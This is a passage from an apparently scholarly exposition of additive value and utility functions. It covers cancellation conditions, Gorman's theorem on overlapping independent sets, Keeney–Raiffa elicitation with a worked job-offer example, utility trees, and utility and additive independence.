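The Thomsen and hexagon conditions concern exact ties, and when attributes have only a few levels there may not be any. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, repeats an example by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which we can turn into a ranking of nine flats from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

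| | Long commute | Medium commute | Short commute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small flat | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium flat | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Large flat | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. The Thomsen condition holds trivially because there are no ties. But consider three of the comparisons:

- The medium flat with a long commute beats the small flat with a medium commute (3 against 2).
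- The small flat with a short commute beats the large flat with a long commute (6 against 5).
- The large flat with a medium commute beats the medium flat with a short commute (8 against 7).

Each size and each commute appears once among the winners and once among the losers, so the two groups have the same total whatever the subvalues. The winners therefore can't all score higher than the options they beat. This ordering violates double cancellation, but only if we state the condition with "at least as good as".

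If either attribute has only two levels, nothing like this can happen. Slinko reports a proof by Krantz and his colleagues that independence is then sufficient. With four levels each, even double cancellation is too weak. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, ranks sixteen outcomes by these scores:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
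| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| x₁ = 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| x₁ = 2 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| x₁ = 3 | 24 | 30 | 33 | 36 |

There are three ties, at 6, 9 and 24. An additive value function would have to satisfy

v₁(0) + v₂(3) = v₁(1) + v₂(1),

v₁(1) + v₂(0) = v₁(0) + v₂(2) and

v₁(2) + v₂(2) = v₁(3) + v₂(0).

Adding the three equations and cancelling gives v₁(2) + v₂(3) = v₁(3) + v₂(1), but those two outcomes score 27 and 30. Yet the table satisfies double cancellation everywhere, so Bergstrom's theorem that double cancellation is sufficient for two goods must also assume continuity, or something like it.

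### Five yes-or-no items

Having more attributes doesn't ensure an additive value function if each has few levels. Suppose someone ranks events by how likely they seem, and adding the same further possibilities to two events never changes which seems likelier. In 1931 the statistician Bruno de Finetti asked whether there is always a probability measure that agrees with such a ranking. An event is a set of possible states, so each state acts as a yes-or-no attribute that is either in the event or not, and the event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its states. De Finetti was therefore in effect asking whether independence guarantees an additive value function for yes-or-no attributes. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it does for up to four attributes but not for five.

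Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list four comparisons from the 1959 ordering that clash. Here they are with five amenities that a flat may have or lack:

| Better | Worse |
| --- | --- |
| garden, parking space | balcony, lift, dishwasher |
| balcony, lift | garden, dishwasher |
| balcony, dishwasher | parking space, lift |
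| lift, dishwasher | balcony |

Each column contains one garden, one parking space, two balconies, two lifts and two dishwashers, so the columns have the same total whatever the subvalues are. But the left side must score higher than the right in every row.

A tenant can have these four preferences without violating independence. Suppose the tenant provisionally scores the garden 10, the balcony 8, the parking space 6, the lift 5 and the dishwasher 3. The two sides of each row in the table then tie, at 16, 13, 11 and 8. The only other ties come from adding the same amenities to both sides of a row. The tenant ranks all 32 combinations by their totals and breaks each tie in favour of the left side. This ranking is complete and transitive, and every comparison depends only on the amenities that the two flats don't share. So every set of amenities is preferentially independent of the others,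 but no additive value function exists. Conder and Slinko use the same method of breaking ties to build larger examples.

### Cancellation conditions of every order

All these contradictions have the same form, and a series of cancellation conditions rules them out. The mth-order condition applies to any m + 1 pairs of outcomes in which, for each attribute, the levels in the second members are a rearrangement of the levels in the first members. It requires that if the first member is at least as good as the second in m of the pairs, it is at most as good in the remaining one. Double cancellation is a case of the second-order condition. The five amenities and the four-by-four table both violate the third-order condition.

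For a finite set of outcomes, the whole series of cancellation conditions is both necessary and sufficient for an additive value function to exist. Such a function is a solution to a finite list of linear inequalities, with the subvalues as the unknowns. The list has no solution only if some of the inequalities, each multiplied by a whole number, add up to the contradiction 0 > 0. All the subvalues must cancel in that sum, which means that the preferences behind those inequalities violate a cancellation condition. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) credits the theorem to Kraft and his colleagues and to the logician Dana Scott.

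*On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) states the theorem in terms of trades. For example, four tenants with identical preferences might have flats with the amenities in the right-hand column of the table. If they exchange amenities to get the combinations on the left, all four are better off, though no amenities have been added. They gain even though independence rules out the kind of complementarity that lets someone with two left shoes gain by trading with someone who has two right shoes.

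Slinko notes that no finite list of cancellation conditions covers every number of items, though finitely many are enough for any given number. Work by Kraft and his colleagues implies that, for n items, we never need to consider more than n + 1 different comparisons at once. Fishburn proved that we sometimes need as many as n − 1 when n is at least five, and conjectured that we never need more. The conjecture holds for five and six items, but Conder and Slinko disproved it for seven by finding orderings in which every contradiction involves at least seven different comparisons.

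Failures of additivity are much easier to find when the set of outcomes is richer. In *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, Root and Sadler (2026) study players whose preferences may or may not be additive across their opponents. If the available actions are varied enough, one needs at most four comparisons to find a failure of additivity. Otherwise, one may have to check arbitrarily long sequences of comparisons.

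The test in *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) helps explain why. It extends the ranking to collections that can contain several copies of an item, and assumes that adding the same things to both sides never changes a comparison. If we start with all the amenities in the left-hand column and replace them row by row with those on the right, each replacement makes the collection worse. But the last one brings back the original collection, which would then have to be worse than itself. Independence alone can't generate this cycle among the 32 flats, since none of them has two balconies. Solvability supplies the missing intermediate outcomes that an argument from independence needs.

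### When only some attributes vary finely

Many problems mix the two kinds of attribute. In medical decisions, Gonzales's example, money and length of life vary finely, but states of health generally do not. If three attributes are solvable without restriction, independence and the Archimedean condition guarantee an additive value function for all the attributes, including the discrete ones. If only two are solvable, we must also assume the Thomsen condition for those two. Gonzales proves in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* that a third attribute with just two levels cannot replace this assumption. Some rent reduction matched each of the tenant's steps, but a garden, which is either present or absent, would match steps of only one size.

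One solvable attribute is not enough to guarantee an additive value function, even when the Thomsen condition holds. In a counterexample from *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, the first attribute can be any number x, and the second has four levels. Three of the levels add 0, 2 and 4 to x. The fourth adds 6 + z²/2, where z is the distance from x to the nearest even number. Because the amount the fourth level adds depends on x, no additive value function exists. The Thomsen condition still holds because this amount repeats every two units of x, and the other levels allow comparisons only between values of x that are two or four units apart.

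Solvable attributes also have to range widely enough. In another of Gonzales's examples, x₁ and x₂ each run from 1 to 2, and a third attribute is either low or high. When it is low, the outcome scores ⅞(x₁ + x₂), and when it is high, the score is the square of that. Independence holds, and so does the Thomsen condition for x₁ and x₂. With the third attribute low and x₁ = 2, raising x₂ from 1.5 to 2 takes the score from about 3.06 to 3.5. With the third attribute high and x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 1 to about 1.14 produces the same change in score. If value were a sum across the attributes, these two rises would have to be worth the same amount. They can't be, because when the third attribute is low, x₁ and x₂ trade one for one, so a rise of 0.5 in x₂ is worth more than a rise of 0.14 in x₁.

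Independence does not detect this because a low and a high outcome that are equally good never have the same x₁ or x₂. In any such pair, x₁ and x₂ are both at least 1.5 in the low outcome and both at most about 1.14 in the high one. Gonzales therefore adds a "scaling" condition, which requires a change in x₁ or x₂ to have the same value at both levels of the third attribute.

With two discrete attributes, the solvable ones may not remove an existing contradiction. Suppose an outcome's value is x₁ + x₂ plus an entry from the four-by-four table, where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1. Changing x₁ and x₂ can shift the total by at most 2, but different entries in the table are at least 3 apart, so these changes can never offset a difference between entries. Gonzales restores the theorem by requiring chains of offsetting changes that connect the levels of the discrete attributes.

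### All-or-nothing goods in ethics

Many things that seem to matter in ethics are all-or-nothing, such as whether someone keeps a promise, whether they have a child, and whether a species survives. If five goods of this kind were all that mattered in a life, someone could accept that every group of them is separable from the rest and still deny that the value of a life is a sum. They would not have to give any good absolute priority, unlike the person who put health before any amount of money.

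With five goods, any disagreement between the person's ranking and one based on adding scores would be slight. Fishburn showed that there are always scores whose totals never reverse the person's ranking of two outcomes, though they may tie outcomes that the person ranks differently, as the provisional scores for the amenities did. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), some orderings of six items have no such scores.

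A defender of addition could insist that betterness must satisfy the higher-order cancellation conditions too. The tenants' trade is probably the best argument for this, since it would be odd if four lives could all improve just by exchanging goods whose value doesn't depend on what accompanies them. But someone who doubted addition may have little reason to accept the conditions. Conder and Slinko say that they look "rather unnatural and complicated" until one restates them in terms of vectors.

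It seems more promising to point out that most lives also contain goods that come in degrees. If some number of weeks of illness would be exactly as bad as breaking a promise, we can measure how bad it is to break the promise in weeks of illness. Two goods that come in degrees are enough to give every all-or-nothing good a definite subvalue, provided that they satisfy the Thomsen condition and can offset any difference in the other goods.

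This does not work for a good that no available amount of comfort could offset. An additive value function may still exist, but the weight of that good remains largely open. Suppose two comforts contribute between 0 and 1 each, and the survival of a species contributes 4. The comforts can never make up for the loss of the species, so changing the 4 to 400 leaves every ranking the same. The ranking therefore gives no basis for claiming that survival matters 100 times as much as full enjoyment of one comfort. Gonzales describes the uniqueness of such scales as "between ordinal and cardinal".

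Ethical goods may also fail to combine freely. Nobody can have a happy marriage without being married, for instance, whereas the standard theorems assume that the ordering covers every combination of levels. Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach*, gives an example with only four outcomes, ranked from best to worst:

(1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, −1, 1), (0, 0, −1, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0).

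On the last two attributes, (0, 0) is better than (−1, 1) when the first two are both at 1 but worse when they are both at 0, so independence fails. A test that changes one shared level at a time will miss this failure because it needs intermediate outcomes, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), that are not available.

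## How many independence judgements must be checked?

Debreu's theorem requires every set of attributes to be preferentially independent of the rest. With n attributes there are 2ⁿ − 2 sets to test, because the empty set and the full set pass trivially. That makes 6 sets for three attributes and 1,022 for ten, which is far too many to check in an interview. In *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968), Gorman showed that if a few well-chosen sets are independent of the rest, all the others must be too.

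### Overlapping sets

Two sets overlap, in Keeney's definition, if they share at least one attribute and neither contains the other. Gorman's theorem concerns two overlapping sets that are each preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. It implies that the following are independent too:

- their union
- their intersection
- their two differences, each consisting of the attributes in one set but not the other
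- their symmetric difference, which consists of the attributes in exactly one of the two sets.

Value also adds up across the three pieces into which the overlap divides the sets. Let a list the levels of the attributes found only in the first set, b the levels of the shared attributes, c the levels of those found only in the second set, and r the levels of everything else. Then there is a value function of the form

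F(f(a) + g(b) + h(c), r),

where F rises with the sum. If a piece contains several attributes, its function can combine them in any way.

The simplest case has three attributes and nothing else. Suppose {1, 2} is independent of attribute 3, and {2, 3} is independent of attribute 1. For a smooth value function U that rises with every attribute, calculus gives a short proof that {1, 3} is independent of attribute 2. Write U₁, U₂ and U₃ for the three partial derivatives. The ratio U₁/U₂ is the rate at which attribute 2 can replace attribute 1, and by the first assumption it does not depend on x₃. By the second, U₃/U₂ does not depend on x₁. So

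U₁/U₂ = a(x₁, x₂) and U₃/U₂ = c(x₂, x₃).

Now change x₁ and x₃ while adjusting x₂ to keep the outcome exactly as good as before. The required x₂ is a function of x₁ and x₃, with slopes −a and −c. Differentiating the first slope by x₃ must give the same result as differentiating the second by x₁, because the adjustment needed in the end is the same whichever attribute we change first. This gives

c · ∂a/∂x₂ = a · ∂c/∂x₂, or (1/a) ∂a/∂x₂ = (1/c) ∂c/∂x₂.

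The left side of the last equation does not involve x₃ and the right side does not involve x₁, so both depend on x₂ alone. Integrating, we get

a = p(x₁) q(x₂) and c = r(x₃) q(x₂).

The rate of exchange between attributes 1 and 3 is therefore a/c = p(x₁)/r(x₃), which does not depend on x₂. The proof also gives the subvalues. If their slopes are p(x₁), 1/q(x₂) and r(x₃), their sum has the same rates of exchange as U everywhere, so it ranks outcomes the same way. Checking two independence judgements is therefore enough to establish all six.

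### When the theorem fails

The proof divides by a and c, which is allowed only if attributes 1 and 3 always make a difference. An attribute is essential if it makes a difference at some levels of the others, and strictly essential if it does so at all levels. Given continuity and ranges without gaps, Gorman's theorem holds if each of the three pieces is strictly essential.

Independence must also be strict, as in the definition used so far. If one level is better than another in some circumstances, it must be better in all circumstances. Non-strict separability is weaker because it allows a preference to become indifference when the other attributes change, as long as it never reverses. George (1984), in *Notes on separable preferences*, gave examples showing that Gorman's theorem fails if the overlapping sets are separable only in this weaker sense.

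It is easy to see how this could happen. Let x₁ and x₃ run from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 12, and let the value be

min(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, 7) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 10).

When x₂ is 0, only the first term varies, and attribute 1 counts twice as much as attribute 3. When x₂ is 12, only the second term varies, and attribute 3 counts twice as much as attribute 1. When x₂ is 7, the value is 7 whatever the levels of the other two. Changing x₃ never reverses a preference over combinations of x₁ and x₂, and changing x₁ never reverses one over combinations of x₂ and x₃. But on attributes 1 and 3, (1, 0) is better than (0, 1) when x₂ is 0 and worse when x₂ is 12. Between these two regions of x₂ is a stretch where neither attribute 1 nor attribute 3 matters, so the trade-offs in one region don't constrain those in the other.

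George conjectured that the theorem would hold for non-strict separability if all the sets involved were strictly essential. Even under these conditions, value might not be a sum over the attributes. Suppose three attributes can take any positive level and we rank outcomes by the lowest of the three levels. Every set of attributes is separable in the non-strict sense, and every attribute is strictly essential, since lowering it far enough always makes the outcome worse. But raising x₁ from 2 to 3 improves the outcome when the other two levels are 5 and makes no difference when one of them is 1. If value were a sum, the increase would add the same amount in both cases.

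### Chains of pairs

With more than three attributes, we can apply Gorman's theorem repeatedly. If {1, 2} and {2, 3} are independent of the rest, so is {1, 2, 3}. This set overlaps {3, 4}, so if {3, 4} is independent too, we can add attribute 4, and so on to the end of the list. The theorem also shows that pairs of attributes that are not neighbours are independent. For example, {1, 3} and {3, 4} overlap, so their symmetric difference, {1, 4}, is independent.

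Keeney and Raiffa state in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) that n − 1 suitable pairs are enough to establish mutual preferential independence among n attributes. For ten attributes, that means nine judgements instead of 1,022. The pairs are suitable if they link all the attributes together, for example by forming a chain or by all sharing one attribute, such as money. Nine pairs chosen from only five of the ten attributes would establish nothing about the other five.

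Larger sets can reduce the number further. Keeney describes a chain of sets in which each one after the first overlaps an earlier one. The sets divide the attributes into groups, where two attributes are in the same group if every set in the chain contains both or neither. By a theorem of Gorman's, every combination of these groups is independent. So if the chain covers all the attributes and tells each one apart from the others, the ordering is strongly separable. Four sets are enough for ten attributes numbered 1 to 10:

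{1, 3, 5, 7, 9}, {2, 3, 6, 7, 10}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and {8, 9, 10}.

But hardly anyone could say with confidence whether their trade-offs among five of ten attributes depend on the other five. Keeney expects judgements about small sets to be easier in general, with exceptions where the attributes form natural groups. He imagines a grid with a column for each period of time and a row for each feature, such as cost or pollution, so that each cell is one attribute. Three features over four years give twelve attributes and 4,094 sets that could be checked, but checking the three rows and four columns would be enough, because every row overlaps every column in a single cell.

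The judgements in a minimal list do not check one another. If a person wrongly accepts one of nine pairs, the error spreads to every set whose independence depends on it. It therefore seems sensible to test a few extra pairs that the theorem does not require. Even then, an interview can only sample what each judgement covers, because the independence of one pair is a claim about all trade-offs between two attributes at all levels of the rest.

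### From questions to a score

In Smith and Dyer's summary of Keeney and Raiffa's procedure, the analyst confirms independence, then finds the subvalues, and then sets the weights. To test a pair of attributes, the analyst asks for a trade-off between them, changes the levels of the other attributes, and asks again.

Suppose someone is comparing jobs by salary, holiday, length of commute and number of office days a week. There are 14 sets of attributes to test for preferential independence, but testing three pairs is enough, so the analyst plans to pair salary with each of the other attributes.

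The analyst describes a job that pays £38,000, with 20 days' holiday, a one-hour commute and five office days, and asks what salary would make it just as good with 27 days' holiday. The job seeker says £35,750. The analyst changes the commute to 36 minutes and the office days to one, and asks again. The answer is still £35,750, so {salary, holiday} passes this test.

Next, the analyst asks how much of a £38,000 salary the job seeker would give up to cut the commute from an hour to 36 minutes. The answer is £4,500 with five office days a week and £600 with one, because the shorter commute saves four hours a week with five office days but only 48 minutes with one. So {salary, commute} is not independent of the rest, and no additive value function over these four attributes can fit the answers.

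The analyst therefore keeps commute and office days together and tests the set {salary, commute, office days}. The job seeker's trade-offs among these three are the same with 20 days' holiday as with 40. This set overlaps {salary, holiday}, so by Gorman's theorem value adds up across holiday, salary, and the pair {commute, office days}. If the job seeker cares about the pair only because of the time spent travelling, the analyst can replace both attributes with hours of travel a week.

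The next step is to give each piece a scale from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, starting with the midpoint. Starting from £38,000, the job seeker would give up £4,500 to cut travel from ten hours to six. Starting again from £38,000, they would give up the same amount to cut it from six hours to none. The two improvements are worth the same, so six hours scores ½. Halving each interval again gives the quarter points, and the same method works for the other scales:

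| Score | Salary | Travel per week | Holiday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £30,000 | 10 hours | 20 days |
| ¼ | £33,500 | 8 hours | 23 days |
| ½ | £38,000 | 6 hours | 27 days |
| ¾ | £43,500 | 3 hours | 32 days |
| 1 | £50,000 | 0 hours | 40 days |

To set the weights, the analyst compares whole ranges. The analyst asks what salary with ten hours of travel would be as good as £30,000 with none. The job seeker says £38,000, which scores ½, so the range of travel is worth half the range of salary. Similarly, £33,500 with 20 days' holiday is as good as £30,000 with 40 days, so the range of holiday is worth a quarter of the range of salary. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 4/7 for salary, 2/7 for travel and 1/7 for holiday.

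The first answer provides a check. Going from 20 to 27 days' holiday adds ½ × 1/7 = 1/14. A salary of £35,750 is halfway between £33,500 and £38,000, so it scores about ⅜. Dropping to it from £38,000 subtracts ⅛ × 4/7, which is also 1/14.

Now take two actual offers. Job A pays £43,500, with 23 days' holiday and a 48-minute commute five days a week, which is eight hours of travel. Job B pays £38,000, with 32 days' holiday and a 45-minute commute twice a week, which is three hours. The scores are

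A: (4/7 × ¾) + (2/7 × ¼) + (1/7 × ¼) ≈ 0.54

B: (4/7 × ½) + (2/7 × ¾) + (1/7 × ¾) ≈ 0.61.

Job B is better. To match it, Job A would have to pay about £46,750.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

The midpoint question is easy to misunderstand. It is tempting to ask simply which level is halfway between the worst and the best, without mentioning what the person would give up. Smith and Dyer show what can happen with the person from the first section who values a stretch of life by multiplying quality of health, the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. Asked for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, since value rises in proportion to quality. But the correct midpoint for an additive value function is about 0.447. Starting from 50 years of life, the person would give up 40 years to raise quality from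 0.2 to 0.447, and also 40 years to raise it from 0.447 to 1:

0.2 × √50 = 0.447 × √10 and 0.447 × √50 = 1 × √10.

Starting from 45 years, the sacrifice would be 36 years in both cases, but the midpoint would be the same. An analyst who used 0.6 and treated the other scales the same way would get an additive formula that can rank lives in the wrong order, even though the person's preferences are strongly separable.

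Smith and Dyer think almost nobody asks the question properly, because it requires finding a quality and a sacrifice that satisfy two indifferences at once. They know of only one application that used the method, and they doubt that even its subjects thought about the second attribute. Most analysts leave out the sacrifice, which is safe only under a further assumption about how large different improvements are.

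Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a method called UTA that avoids these questions. It asks a person to rank some options they know well, and a computer then looks for subvalues whose sums reproduce the ranking. If there are none, the computer can find the closest fit, or the analyst can ask the person to reconsider. This is less demanding, but finding such subvalues shows only that some sum agrees with the comparisons made so far. A ranking of a few options may be consistent with many different sums, and with preferences that are not additive at all.

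### An engineering firm's objectives

Real interviews do reveal failures of independence. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes Keeney's work with Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms. In 1972, a planning committee had scored the group's objectives on twelve attributes, using an additive value function whose weights did not explicitly account for the attributes' ranges. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, revised the list of attributes and tested pairs of them for preferential independence, using Nair's preferences.

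Most pairs seemed to pass. But at one point they considered splitting the attribute for increases in base pay into three: one for senior principals, one for junior principals and associates, and one for candidates for associate. They found that how much profit Nair would give up to raise the candidates' pay depended on what the other two groups received. If the others got large increases, it seemed fair to give up more profit to bring the candidates closer to them. The pair {retained profits, candidates' pay} was therefore not independent of the rest.

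Among the three pay attributes, the trade-off between any two groups' pay did not depend on the third group's pay when everything else was fixed, so an additive value function for pay alone existed. Keeney and Nair could have used it, but they went back to a single attribute for base pay because it was simpler, and trusted the committee members to keep fairness in mind.

The trade-off between another pair, incentive pay and retained profits, was not quite independent of base pay, because base pay and incentive pay partly serve the same purpose. After much checking, they accepted independence as a reasonable approximation. The final list had ten attributes, and Nair judged all 45 pairs to be independent within the ranges considered, though nine suitable pairs would have been enough. Nine trade-off questions then fixed the relative weights. In one, Nair was indifferent between retaining profits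 of 3% of fees with no growth in the retirement plan and retaining nothing with 30% growth in the plan.

Keeney then constructed a utility function for risky choices, which requires stronger conditions. The example is still good evidence that the test can catch real mistakes, because the attribute for pay looked easy to split until someone asked about a trade-off. It also shows how much depends on judgement, since no rule determined that one failure was serious and the other negligible.

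### Utility trees

When full additivity fails, some sets of attributes may still be separable. If two of these sets partly overlap, with neither containing the other, Gorman's theorem applies. Otherwise, any two sets either share no attributes or are nested, so they form a tree in which large groups branch into smaller ones. Economists call this a utility tree.

Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, give every separable group an index of its own, like the shopper's index for food in the first section. With m such groups, the value has the form

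F(f₁(X₁), …, fₘ(Xₘ)),

where Xᵢ lists the levels of the attributes in group i and F rises with each index. If every combination of groups is separable as well, and there are at least three groups, F can be a function of the sum f₁ + … + fₘ. Each fᵢ may have branches of its own. Some attributes may also stay outside any separable group, and Gorman called these "free sectors".

The job seeker's tree has three main branches, salary, holiday and travel, and the travel branch divides into commute and office days. Value adds up across the main branches but not within travel. If each of the four original attributes had five levels, there would be 625 possible jobs. A value function that was additive over all four attributes would need 20 subvalues, while the tree would need at most 35: five for salary, five for holiday and 25 for the combinations of commute and office days. The job seeker can still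 say how much salary an hour less travel is worth, but a shorter commute has no fixed value because its value depends on the number of office days.

The firm's pay attributes could form a tree in which value adds up at both levels and yet not overall. Suppose the total value is

G(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) + s,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the subvalues of the three groups' pay within the pay branch, and s is the subvalue of retained profits. If G is not a straight line, the worth of a rise in the candidates' pay, measured in profits, depends on what the other groups receive. So the analyst can't simply remove the brackets and treat the four terms as one sum.

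Trees are useful for dividing up decisions. In 1957 the economist Robert Strotz described a consumer who first splits her income among branches such as food and clothing, then spends each budget separately. For the second step, it is enough that each branch is separable, as with the shopper's food budget. But as Blackorby and colleagues explain, if she wants to set the budgets in the first step using one price index for each branch, instead of the price of every item, her preferences must meet further conditions, which Gorman studied in 1959.

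Blackorby and colleagues also stress that separability can run in one direction only. For example, the gourmets whose choice of wine depends on the main course may still rank the dishes in the same order whatever the wine. Food is then separable from wine, so they can choose a dish before looking at the wine list, but wine is not separable from food, so they need to know the dish before they choose a wine.

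## Does an additive ranking also settle risky choices and amounts of value?

The job seeker in the last section knew exactly what each job would be like. Suppose another employer pays partly in bonuses, so that its job has an even chance of scoring ¼ or ¾ on the job seeker's additive scale, while a rival job scores ½ for certain. The interview only established a ranking of sure outcomes, so the jobs' equal average scores don't show that they are equally good. Squaring every score would preserve that ranking but put the uncertain job ahead, with an average of 5/16 against 4/16 for the certain one. Taking square roots instead, which also preserves the ranking, would put the uncertain job behind.

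Preferential independence concerns only sure outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these scales to another. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, warn that an additive function for sure outcomes may not be suitable for risky choices. This is a serious limitation because, they think, real decisions hardly ever involve outcomes that are certain and all arrive at the same time.

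A ranking of sure outcomes settles some risky choices. Abbas (2010) points out in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that we don't need any further numbers if the worst possible result of one option is better than the best possible result of the other. For most other gambles, we need a scale on which averages are meaningful.

### A scale for gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to build such a scale from preferences between gambles. For any job between the best and worst on offer, the job seeker names the probability p at which a gamble with chance p of the best job, and otherwise the worst, is as good as getting the job in between for certain. That probability is the job's utility. If the job seeker's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, the job seeker always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.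 Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

A utility function U also ranks sure outcomes, so it is a value function. If v is an additive value function for the same ordering, then U = φ(v) for some increasing function φ. The ranking of sure outcomes determines v, up to its zero and unit, but does not determine φ. Abbas describes a procedure in which the analyst first finds v and then finds φ by asking about gambles over v alone. The answers also fix the person's attitude to risks in each attribute, so the analyst can't then choose a separate utility function for salary.

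Expected utility is itself a sum, with one term for each thing that might happen. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain that one of the conditions behind it, Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", is mathematically the same as strong separability, with possible states of the world as the attributes. Still, someone can accept expected utility without accepting sums across ordinary attributes, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's reason for their own independence condition applies only to gambles. The possible results of a gamble exclude one another, so they cannot complement one another, whereas the attributes of a single outcome occur together and can. Petrol makes a car more useful to someone who has both, but not to someone who wins one or the other on the toss of a coin.

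### Utility independence

A set of attributes is utility independent of the rest if the ranking of gambles that involve only those attributes does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. As Keeney notes, utility independence implies preferential independence, since a sure outcome is just a gamble with one possible result. In symbols, if a lists the levels of the attributes in the set and r lists the levels of the rest, the condition is that

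U(a, r) = f(r) + g(r)h(a), with g(r) always positive.

Changing r can shift or stretch the scale on which we measure a, but neither change affects which gamble has the higher expected utility.

The converse fails, and one of Abbas's examples shows why. Suppose someone values two years' income by the additive value function x + βy, where x is this year's income, y is next year's, and β is a discount factor. Suppose also that their utility is the logarithm of this total, and that they can have either £20,000 this year or an even chance of £50,000 or nothing.

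- If next year's income is worth £10,000 after discounting, the safe option brings the total to £30,000. The gamble leads to £60,000 or £10,000, which is only as good as a certain total of about £24,500, so the person plays safe.
- If next year's income is worth £100,000, the safe option brings the total to £120,000. The gamble is as good as a certain total of about £122,500, so the person takes it.

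The ranking of gambles on this year's income therefore depends on next year's income, although the ranking of sure incomes is additive. It would not depend on next year's income if the utility function were −e^(−γ(x + βy)), where γ is a positive constant. That function equals −e^(−γx) multiplied by e^(−γβy). For any fixed y, the second factor multiplies the expected utility of every gamble by the same positive number, so their ranking stays the same.

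### Additive independence

The utility function itself is a sum only if preferences meet a stronger condition, additive independence. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) defines this as indifference between any two gambles that give each attribute's values the same probabilities, even if the attributes vary together differently in the two gambles.

With two attributes, the standard test compares two gambles:

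- an even chance of (best, best) or (worst, worst)
- an even chance of (best, worst) or (worst, best).

Both gambles give each attribute an even chance of its best or worst level. They differ only in whether the best levels occur together, so someone whose utility function is additive must be indifferent between them.

Bacchus and Grove give an example with these utilities:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
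| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

Each attribute is utility independent of the other, because this person always prefers a higher chance of health, whether rich or poor, and a higher chance of wealth, whether healthy or sick. The ranking of sure outcomes is also additive. If we give health a subvalue of 2 and wealth a subvalue of 1, the four outcomes total 3, 2, 1 and 0, which matches the person's ranking.

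One gamble gives each of the four outcomes a probability of ¼, so its expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. Another gives an even chance of both health and wealth or neither, so its expected utility is 5/2. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but this person prefers the second, so additive independence fails. The gap is larger in the standard test, which replaces the first gamble with an even chance of health alone or wealth alone, for an expected utility of only 3/2.

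In 1965 Fishburn proved that additive independence is enough for an additive utility function. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* assumes nothing about continuity and allows attributes of any kind, including the yes-or-no items that caused so much trouble for sure outcomes. For two attributes the proof takes two lines. Fix a reference level for each, x⁰ and y⁰, and apply the test to these and any other levels x and y. Indifference means that

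U(x, y) + U(x⁰, y⁰) = U(x, y⁰) + U(x⁰, y), so

U(x, y) = U(x, y⁰) + [U(x⁰, y) − U(x⁰, y⁰)].

The first term on the right depends only on x, and the bracketed term depends only on y. This proof is much easier than Debreu's because expected utility already provides a scale on which sums make sense.

The proof uses the test at every pair of levels. Testing just the best and worst levels is enough only if each attribute is also utility independent of the other. For example, let U = x + y + xy(1 − x), where x and y run from 0 to 1. The last term is zero whenever x is 0 or 1, so U passes the test at the extremes, even though the term adds ¼ at x = ½ and y = 1.

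If a utility function is additive, it is also an additive value function for sure outcomes. Additive value functions are unique up to a common unit and separate zeros, so φ must be a straight line. The analyst can check this with the job seeker's trade-offs between salary and travel, which placed £38,000 halfway in value between £30,000 and £50,000. If additive independence holds, a job with an even chance of paying £30,000 or £50,000 must be as good as one that pays £38,000 for certain. A job seeker with the same additive ranking of sure jobs who would accept £36,000 instead of the gamble does not have an additive utility function.

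Two attributes may also be additively independent only when we hold a third fixed. Suppose the job seeker values a short commute and a long holiday more when there are more office days, but, for any given number of office days, doesn't mind how the risks to commute and holiday are combined. Bacchus and Grove showed that utility in such cases is a sum of two overlapping terms, one for commute and office days and one for holiday and office days.

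When additive independence is applied to people instead of attributes, it means indifference to whether their good and bad fortunes coincide. This indifference follows from the premises of John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up people's utilities.

### Sums or products

If at least three attributes are mutually preferentially independent, and one of them is utility independent of the rest, then the utility function is either a sum or a product across the attributes. These conditions are stronger than those for an additive ranking but weaker than additive independence. The result is in Keeney (1974), *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, and in Keeney's textbook with Raiffa. It requires only as many assumptions as there are attributes. For ten attributes, nine pairs that all share one attribute must each be preferentially independent of the rest, and the shared attribute must be utility independent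 of the rest. With only two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.

Calculus shows where the two forms come from, if we assume that the functions are smooth. Let s be the subvalue of the utility independent attribute and t the total of the other subvalues, so that U = φ(s + t). Utility independence means that

φ(s + t) = f(t) + g(t)h(s).

Differentiating by s gives φ′(s + t) = g(t)h′(s). If we take logarithms and differentiate by s again, g(t) drops out:

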